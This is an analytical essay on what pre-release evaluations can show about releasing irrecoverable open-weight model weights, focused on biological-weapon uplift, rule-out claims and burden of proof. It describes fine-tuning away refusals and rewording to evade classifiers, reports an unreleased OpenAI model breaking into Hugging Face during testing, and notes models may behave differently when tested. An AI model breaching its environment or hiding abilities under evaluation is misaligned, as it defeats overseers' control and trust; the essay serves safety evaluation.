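# What indirect tests can justify about releasing AI model weights that cannot be recalled

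## What is released, and why the evidence is indirect

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Meta has published its Llama series, and Chinese companies now publish the most capable open-weight models. These releases have benefits. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so less wealthy researchers and communities can study or adapt one only if somebody else publishes it. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own machines and keep sensitive data to themselves.

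Unlike most decisions in software, publishing a model's parameters cannot be undone. The developer therefore has to determine before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody can test this directly by trying to make one.

### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. They determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training repeatedly adjusts them against examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, which take up about 65 gigabytes and fit on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, but anyone with a good internet connection can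 copy it in an afternoon.

Most people never handle a model's weights because they use a hosted model, which runs on its operator's servers, through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). There are steps between hosting and unrestricted publication. Some operators let customers adapt a hosted model without handing over the weights, and some developers publish weights under a licence that restricts their use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights, because the developer's control over the model ends there. A licence does not move that boundary, since it gives the developer a claim against users it can identify but little against anyone else.

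Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It may change the weights only slightly and still change the model's behaviour a great deal. Developers use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Someone who wants the model to behave worse can also use it, and it needs only a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

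### One request by two routes

When someone asks a hosted chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the question goes to the operator's servers. There, a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories, can check the question for signs of a dangerous purpose, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. This question is harmless and useful, so the user gets an answer. If the same person then asks how to produce a dangerous gas by mixing the products, and rewords the question after each refusal, the classifier can block the messages, and the operator's staff can investigate the pattern and close the account. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, screens requests for hacking and biological weapons risks and can shut down accounts.

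Protections of this kind are system-level safeguards, which operate outside the model and depend on the operator's servers. Model-level safeguards, mainly a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, are part of the weights. OpenAI, for example, trained the gpt-oss models to decline requests for illicit advice, and that training still has an effect when no classifier is running.

The same person could instead download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer, and ask it about cleaning products. The answer would probably be much the same. No classifier checks the text unless the user has installed one, no operator keeps a record, and there is no account to close. The model may still refuse the second question, because its training to refuse is stored in the downloaded weights, but the user can change those weights. *Media Monitor* notes that researchers have found it surprisingly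 easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues add that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so, and that their concern is with the few who are highly motivated.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists four protections for the company's own models: alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only alignment is a property of the weights. A business that builds a product on gpt-oss may have to supply the other three itself, as OpenAI warned in the model card, and a malicious user would leave them out.

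### Why a release cannot be undone

Platforms where developers publish models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a file, which deters many casual users but doesn't remove the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The operator of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but when the developer of an open-weight model publishes a corrected version, nobody has to adopt it, and anyone who values the flaw has good reason to keep the old one. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access."

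A developer often loses control of a model on an identifiable date. The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. During those eleven days, Moonshot could have tightened its filters, banned a user or dropped the plan to publish. Once the weights are published, a developer can apply filters and ban users only on its own servers, and anyone it blocks can run a copy of the model elsewhere.

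A developer that keeps a model's weights in-house can correct its mistakes, though not always in time to prevent harm. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. The change came too late to prevent the break-in, but a developer that misjudges a model and has already published its weights has no comparable remedy.

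A judgement about releasing weights therefore has to be right in advance and stay right as people find better ways to use and retrain the copies. Irreversibility alone is not a reason to withhold every model. Bengio and colleagues write that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of release may outweigh the additional risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. But because release can't be undone, the developer needs its evidence beforehand, when it is hardest to get.

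### Testing by proxy

Testing directly whether a model helps people make a biological weapon would mean letting people try to make one, which no responsible evaluator will do. Evaluators instead use proxy tests, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's proxies included questions about laboratory protocols and about troubleshooting virology experiments.

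Evaluators would like to use such tests to learn the model's uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other resources available to them. Researchers can measure uplift on a harmless task by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. The comparison matters because a model can answer hard questions correctly and still provide no uplift if people could quickly find the same answers by searching.

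Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or training. For example, users of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can set how much the model reasons before it answers, without changing its weights. By OpenAI's own figures, its score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50.4% at the lowest setting to 92.5% at the highest, both without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, its score rose from 5.2% at the lowest setting without tools to 19.0% at the highest setting with them. A low score on a biology test may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out, and testers cannot tell which from the score alone.

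### The "High" threshold

Developers turn test results into decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say a model requires extra protection. A widely used example comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

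In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what a person would have with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the higher level, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could, when connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the full production of a biological threat without human intervention.

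"High" is thus defined by uplift, and applying it requires judgements that test scores cannot settle. Someone has to decide how much assistance is meaningful and how far a novice must get before the assistance counts as enabling. OpenAI also chose the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so help that other recent AI models already give does not reduce the measured assistance. In practice, OpenAI checks whether a model reaches "indicative thresholds" on its evaluations, which it treats as signs that the model may have reached "High".

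OpenAI's rules allow it to deploy a "High" model once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A hosted model can meet that condition with classifiers, monitoring and account bans, but an open-weight model has little to replace them because anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. "High" is therefore close to an upper limit for open-weight releases, and the developer has to show that the model stays below it even after a capable attacker has modified it.

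This wording dates from April 2025 and may change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reports that the company had found the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* designated the Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

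As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 3 trillion parameters, available on its servers on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had overtaken Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open model in cybersecurity is GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. American companies also publish weights. Thinking Machines released a small model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

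Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and in October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap shifts quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at release, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. None of these figures measures weapons-related biology, but they suggest that an ability that worries a closed model's developer today may become a concern for an open model's developer within a year.

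Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers of closed models could not rule out, based on their tests, that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released their models with additional safeguards that they control. A developer about to publish weights has no equivalent safeguards, so it must either resolve the doubt with evidence or accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

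Some researchers think that the evidence cannot justify a release. The machine learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe." Taken strictly, that would count against every release, even of models far too weak to help anyone with a weapon. Few people are that strict about small models, so some evidence must be good enough for some releases. The question is what a test would have to show before a release was justified.

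## Stating the claim and deciding who must prove it

A developer who tests a model before release may be trying to show that the model has a dangerous ability (a rule-in claim) or that it lacks one, even after a stated kind of actor modifies it (a rule-out claim). The case for publishing weights usually depends on a rule-out claim, which is harder to establish because a low test score can have several causes besides a lack of ability.

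### Why one result can support one claim and not the other

*Biorisk-gym* (Dalal, Kasarla and Laino, 2026) describes the usual multiple-choice biology benchmarks as rule-out tests. On this account, a model that fails one is not dangerous, but a model that passes may or may not be a serious threat. A rule-in test would be hard enough that passing it showed a serious threat with high confidence. Dalal and colleagues consider uplift studies ideal, but these usually take months, much longer than the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

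The 2024 blog post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* explains why passing such a test shows little about whether a model is dangerous. A model that knows obscure facts about viruses may be unable to work out why an experiment failed. A model that can work this out for an expert may still be of little use to a novice, who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the advice. A sceptic can therefore accept a high score on a test of either ability and still reasonably doubt that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

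Studies with human participants have the same difficulty. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That result supports a rule-in claim about writing protocols, but not one about producing a virus. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. That doesn't establish a rule-out claim, because a trial with too few participants can miss a real effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead recommends equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude any effect larger than a limit set in advance.

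When Dalal and colleagues treat a model's failure on a benchmark as reassuring, they assume that the test was likely to reveal the ability if the model had it. But a low score may reflect poor elicitation (such as weak prompts or a lack of tools), a refusal or a badly chosen test. In a test of protocol troubleshooting by the startup FutureHouse, for example, models performed well below PhD researchers, but only the researchers could use tools. Elicitation matters much less for a high score. A model that answers difficult questions correctly despite poor prompts and no tools would probably score even higher with better prompts and tools, so the result is still informative. The main exception is a model that has memorised leaked test questions.

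Researchers disagree about how far better testing can solve this problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, takes a less strict view. It treats ordinary question-and-answer tests as a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and argues that testers can get a tighter upper bound by modifying the model themselves, as an attacker would. An attacker who does better than the testers could still exceed that bound.

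*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes an inability argument, that the model lacks the dangerous ability, from an argument that the model, with its safeguards in place, reliably refuses to use it. Developers of hosted models can use either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects developers to begin with inability arguments and to need other arguments once their models cross dangerous thresholds. A developer of open weights can't count on refusals after release, so it has to rely on inability arguments even as they become weakest. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, advises lowering confidence in an inability argument as test results approach the threshold.

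### Writing a rule-out claim in full

"This model is not dangerous in biology" is too vague to test. A testable version has to specify the ability, the actor, the budget, the time span and the permitted modifications. With invented figures, it might read as follows:

*For two years after release, the model will not raise the chance that three biology graduates with no virology experience, $50,000 and six months can produce a known dangerous virus by more than five percentage points over what they could achieve with the internet alone. This holds even if someone spends $100,000 removing the model's refusals, training it further on published biology and connecting it to search tools.*

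**Ability.** If the developer doesn't name an outcome and an amount of help, no result can contradict the claim. The amount also determines how large a test has to be. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats a negative claim as a statistical test of whether the true success rate is below a stated limit. It found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were too small to support the policy claims attached to them. In the invented example, suppose 20 groups attempt a safe substitute task with the model and none succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 groups with no successes.

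**Actor.** A trained virologist may need no help, while someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail whatever the model tells them. Testers who haven't specified the actor don't know whom to recruit, and critics can object that they chose the wrong people. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found large differences. For biological and similar weapons, Amazon refers only to "a non-subject matter expert". For hacking, the startup Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no actor. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control after release.

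Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. A claim about how novices could misuse a model therefore has to allow for modifications that no novice could make.

**Budget.** Without a spending limit, the claim is false for almost any model, because a rich enough actor could keep training it until it became dangerous. The limit also determines how hard testers should try. Zhang asks whether a tester should give a model 5 attempts at each problem or 100, and the choice can change the result. A model that solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 5 attempts and a 99% chance in 100.

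**Time span.** The claim needs to specify how long the actor works and how long the claim is meant to hold. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out the standard structure of an inability argument, requires the model to remain incapable even as people modify it "during the deployment window". That window ends when the operator retires a hosted model, but it never ends for published weights, so a claim about them with no end date depends on every tool and training method that anyone will ever invent. A developer can defend a two-year claim, but should state that the weights will still be available after the two years end.

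**Permitted modifications.** If the claim covers only the model as released, a developer can satisfy it by training the model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Cases* avoids this by starting from an unrestricted model. A red team, acting as attackers, identifies ways to cause harm and designs proxy tests for them. The developer then fine-tunes the model to do well on those tests and must show that the model still fails. The argument also requires evidence that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies.

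### How far a low score should change the estimate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous as the claim defines it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. A safe model scores low 95% of the time, so 760 of the 800 score low and 40 score high.

First, the developer tests the models with their safeguards on. The safeguards hide so much ability that 140 of the 200 dangerous models (70%) score low. In total 900 models score low, so about 16% of the low scorers are dangerous. A low score therefore reduces the estimated risk that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 16%.

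The developer then tests the worst case by removing refusals and fine-tuning each model before scoring it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If a dangerous model now scores low only 15% of the time, 30 dangerous models score low alongside the same 760 safe ones, and the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous falls to about 4%.

| Test | Dangerous models scoring low | Safe models scoring low | Risk after a low score | Risk after a high score |
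|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 140 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 16% | 60% |
| Worst case | 30 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 4% | 81% |

With the safeguards on, a high score raises the estimated risk from 20% to 60%, while a low score barely changes it. So this weak test can support a rule-in claim but is nearly useless for a rule-out claim.

Repeating the weak test improves it less than it may seem to, because the results aren't independent. A model that refused in the first round will probably refuse in the next four. If the results were independent, five low scores in a row would cut the risk to about 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about expert testers. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial.

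The most important number in the example is the chance that a dangerous model scores low. Kaur recommends measuring it with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. If the test often misses the ability in the reference model, a low score is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost none publish the detection rate. Even a published rate could be too favourable if the new model performs differently when it detects that it is being tested.

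The remaining risk also depends on the starting estimate. If that estimate were 50% instead of 20%, a low score on the worst-case test would leave a risk of about 14%, compared with about 0.3% if it were 2%. This is why few people demand elaborate tests of very small models, and why a test that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for a stronger one.

### How irreversibility changes the standard

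Whether a 4% risk is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to publish a dangerous model compared with withholding a safe one. Kaur derives the rule that if the first error is ten times as bad as the second, the developer should release only when the odds are at least ten to one that the model is safe. In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1. A low score with safeguards on raises them to about 5 to 1, and a low score on the worst-case test raises them to about 25 to 1. Only the worst-case result therefore justifies release if the first error is ten times as bad, and neither result does if it is a hundred times as bad.

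Irreversibility raises that ratio because a mistaken release can keep causing harm for as long as anyone has a copy. Withholding a safe model is usually a smaller mistake because the developer can still release it later.

Economists study choices of this kind as real options, meaning opportunities to make a commitment now or later. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, applies this approach to AI products and separates cheap patches that a company can easily reverse from costlier changes that it cannot. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) gives a standard rule for a commercial launch. A company that can wait should launch only once the expected value exceeds the cost by a margin, which grows with uncertainty. The margin compensates for losing the chance to decide later with better information.

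In the earlier example, suppose that publishing a safe model brings 10 units of benefit, publishing a dangerous one does 100 units of harm, and withholding does neither. Without any test, publishing has an expected value of −12 units, so the developer should withhold. The test with safeguards on doesn't help, because the developer would withhold whatever the result. Even after a low score, publishing has a negative expected value. The worst-case test can change the decision, so it can be worth waiting for. If it takes three months and the delay loses 1 unit of benefit, testing first and publishing only after a low score has an expected value of about 3.8 units.

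If the developer only hosts the model and can withdraw it quickly, a dangerous model might do 5 units of harm instead of 100. Releasing immediately would then be worth 7 units, and waiting for the test about 6.7. So with the same model and test, the developer should release the hosted version now and hold back the weights.

This argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting is more valuable when the expected information is more precise, but that irreversibility can also favour acting early. In its example of climate policy, emissions build up while governments wait. An AI developer would face a similar problem if delay caused losses that a later release couldn't repair. The hope of knowing more later is therefore a weak reason to wait unless someone has named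 the test, the completion date and the result that would permit release.

### Who should carry the burden

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer begins with its control over the evidence. Before release, only the developer has the weights, so only it can run a worst-case test or allow someone else to. It also chooses the release date, while the public bears much of the risk. If outsiders had to prove danger first, a developer could prevail by not testing for it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report explaining what went wrong. Casper and colleagues conclude that missing evidence is a reason to require companies to produce it.

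They also warn against treating a clean record as proof of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Kaur compares this to medicine, where early drug approvals relied on small trials in which nobody observed serious harm. After failures such as thalidomide, regulators began to require trials large enough to support manufacturers' claims.

On the other side, an unlimited burden of proof would in practice ban release, because nobody can prove a universal negative. There is always another prompt, training method or attacker to test. Zhang reports that even Anthropic, with extensive evaluations, acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Kaur's calculations show how quickly the demand for proof can become impractical.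 Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model produces harmful output once in 10,000 prompts or half as often. Shifting the odds a hundredfold toward the lower rate would take about 92,000 independent prompts without a harmful answer.

Delaying a release also harms some people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar one another way. A state agency or criminal group may steal a model, copy one through its hosted service or use a foreign release, while a small organisation trying to defend itself may be unable to do any of these. In Commey's illustrative model, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years, so withholding gives the adversaries a head start. Commey doesn't conclude that developers should always release. Each of the four policies studied,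 which ranged from strictly controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, came out best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions. How often each came out best depended heavily on the ranges chosen for those assumptions. The argument may also be weaker in biology, if defenders there need vaccines, equipment and disease surveillance more than they need the model.

A further objection concerns government power. Casper and colleagues quote Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. That is reasonable to ask of a state that wants to prohibit a release, but it doesn't settle what a developer should require of itself before releasing weights it can't recall. The state also doesn't have to wait for a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction and technical analysis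 as evidence alongside observed harm.

The developer should bear the burden of proof, but only for a claim that names an actor, a budget and an end date. The objection that no one can prove a universal negative rules out "this model can never help anyone", but it is much weaker against a claim this specific. Kaur's figure of 92,000 applies to a fixed list of prompts, and a more discriminating test needs far fewer trials. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, three independent campaigns without success raise the odds that the model is acceptable more than a hundredfold. The calculation should also include losses from delay, as part of the harm of withholding a safe model. Those losses may justify accepting less evidence, but they don't make outsiders better placed than the developer to produce it.

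Both sides can also move the standard once they have seen the results. A developer whose model passes a test can say the test was too easy to show danger, and a critic can respond to a low score by asking for another test. *dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes agreeing in advance on tests realistic enough to justify costly action. The ideal it suggests is a trial in which novices try to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with AI help and half with only the internet. The post leaves open whether a 5% success rate in that trial would be alarming enough or whether it would take 50%.

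## Choosing biology tests that can bear on the claim

Making a biological weapon takes several stages, and someone who can't complete one of them fails. One of OpenAI's question sets, built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, divides the process into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A developer making a rule-out claim therefore only needs to show that its model gives too little help with one step that the actor in the claim couldn't complete alone. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe most of their tests as harmless proxies for "key bottleneck steps".

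### The necessary-step argument

Suppose a project has five steps, using invented numbers. A novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four and a 2% chance of completing the fifth, so the chance of completing all five is about 0.1%. A model that raises the chance for each of the four easier steps to 90% but doesn't help with the fifth brings the total to about 1.3%. However much it helps with the easier steps, the total cannot exceed 2%. If the model instead raises the chance for only the fifth step, to 50%, the total is still only about 3%.

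Failing a test of the hardest step is therefore evidence that the danger from a model is limited, while passing shows only that one obstacle is gone. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight AI developers' tests for Epoch AI. They call high benchmark scores "highly ambiguous" and, like Dalal and colleagues, find low scores more informative.

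The ceiling applies to the total chance of success, not to how many times the model multiplies that chance. In the example, help with the four easier steps made success about ten times as likely. The argument therefore better supports a claim about the increase in percentage points than a claim that the model will not, say, double anyone's chances.

It also requires that the step is necessary, that no other person or tool could get the actor through it, and that the test measures the help the actor would need.

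Whether a step is necessary depends on the route an attacker takes. Sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by working in a laboratory and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. These estimates are the judgement of scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, not experimental results. But if they are right, a model's failure on questions about unusual laboratory problems is weak evidence that it could not help a novice on the simplest route.

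A necessary step is also not a bottleneck if the attacker can get help with it elsewhere. An accomplice, an instructional video or a second AI model might supply what the tested model lacks, and automated laboratories might eventually supply manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. AutoDNA doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work this way, but the prospect of such laboratories is another reason to put an end date on a claim that relies on a novice's lack of manual skill.

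The third premise fails if the test is harder than the real step, because a model could then fail the test and still be helpful. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) measures whether models can write complete, workable plans for molecular cloning, a standard way of assembling and copying DNA. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and left 14 of 50 protocol-writing tasks unsolved after ten attempts at each. Its failed plans typically looked complete but contained an error that an experienced biologist would catch. Someone with a nearly correct plan can try it, see it fail and ask again, or show it to somebody more experienced. The low score is therefore good evidence that the model can't reliably plan this work alone, but much weaker evidence that it can't help a person do it.

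### The main question-based tests

Developers rely heavily on written questions because they are quick to run and their results are easy to compare between models. Four tests recur in OpenAI's work, including one from SecureBio and one that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific.

| Test | What the model has to do | Format | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshoot virology experiments, often using images | 322 questions; a correct answer picks out all the true statements | 22.1% on average, in the experts' own specialities |
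| ProtocolQA (OpenAI's version) | Find errors that the test's makers inserted into published protocols | Short written answers, which another AI model marks | 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in protocols that scientists have used themselves and that are not online | Short written answers, one for each of 52 protocols | 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs |
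| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting set | Answer questions on know-how from all five stages | Multiple choice | 80%, using the experts' most common answer to each question |

The baselines aren't equivalent because the VCT figure is an average virologist's score, while the tacit knowledge figure is the score of a group's pooled answers, which are usually better than a typical member's.

The VCT's marking also exaggerates the gap between models and people. Each question lists four to ten statements, and misjudging one makes the whole answer wrong. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would get about 23% of the questions right, while someone who judged 92% correctly would get about 61% right. So a score nearly three times as high may reflect a much smaller difference in knowledge.

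Scores on the VCT have risen quickly. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outperformed every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61%, excluding any questions it refused. The model scored about the same on a revised version of the test that SecureBio designed to be harder to answer using shortcuts, which suggests that it isn't just exploiting the wording of the questions.

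Results on the protocol tests depend on the format. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench, the multiple-choice collection that includes ProtocolQA, to be largely saturated by June 2025. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss, even after fine-tuning, still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols in short written answers. A model that can recognise an error among several options may be unable to find one unprompted, which an attacker would usually need to do. Ho and Berg also doubt that inserted errors resemble those that people make in a laboratory, and note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI nevertheless still used ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026).

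### When models pass the experts

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can hardly distinguish between them. A test stops being useful for a rule-out claim before it is saturated. When a model scores 61% on the VCT, the test can still show whether another model is better, but that score is far above the experts', so a developer can't cite it as evidence that its model lacks the ability. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that many biology tests had reached this point by December 2025.

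A test that the leading models have saturated may still be informative about a small open-weight model that does badly on it. But a score below the expert baseline offers limited reassurance, because a typical rule-out claim is about novices, and a model that knows less than a virologist may still know far more than novices could find out for themselves. The more relevant comparison is with novices who have only the internet, and most benchmarks don't include them.

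One response is to write harder tests. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests, built from charts and images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another new test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without help. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on that test would be concerning, and until it does, a low score can give little support to a rule-out claim.

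Ho and Berg's review found that in mid-2025, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The other evaluations were often too poorly described for outsiders to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, for instance, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, which taken literally is 125%. Anthropic had not published the scoring range that might have explained this. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but they don't think this explains every omission.

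Ho and Berg could find no published information on biological risk evaluations from four of the eight developers: xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The last three are major publishers of open weights. The existing tests barely covered manual skill or access to a laboratory, the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out.

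### Trials with novices

Researchers can address some of these gaps by giving AI to novices and comparing them with a control group. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this for work on a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They recruited ten people from fields such as philosophy and English, who alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds each worked under one of the two conditions, mostly on a single programming task. The study used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants working with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025.

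Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On many of these questions, a participant could score well by copying the model's answer, so the study mainly shows that novices can obtain much of the knowledge that benchmarks measure, and it doesn't show that they could use it at a laboratory bench.

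The research organisation Active Site tested that in the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

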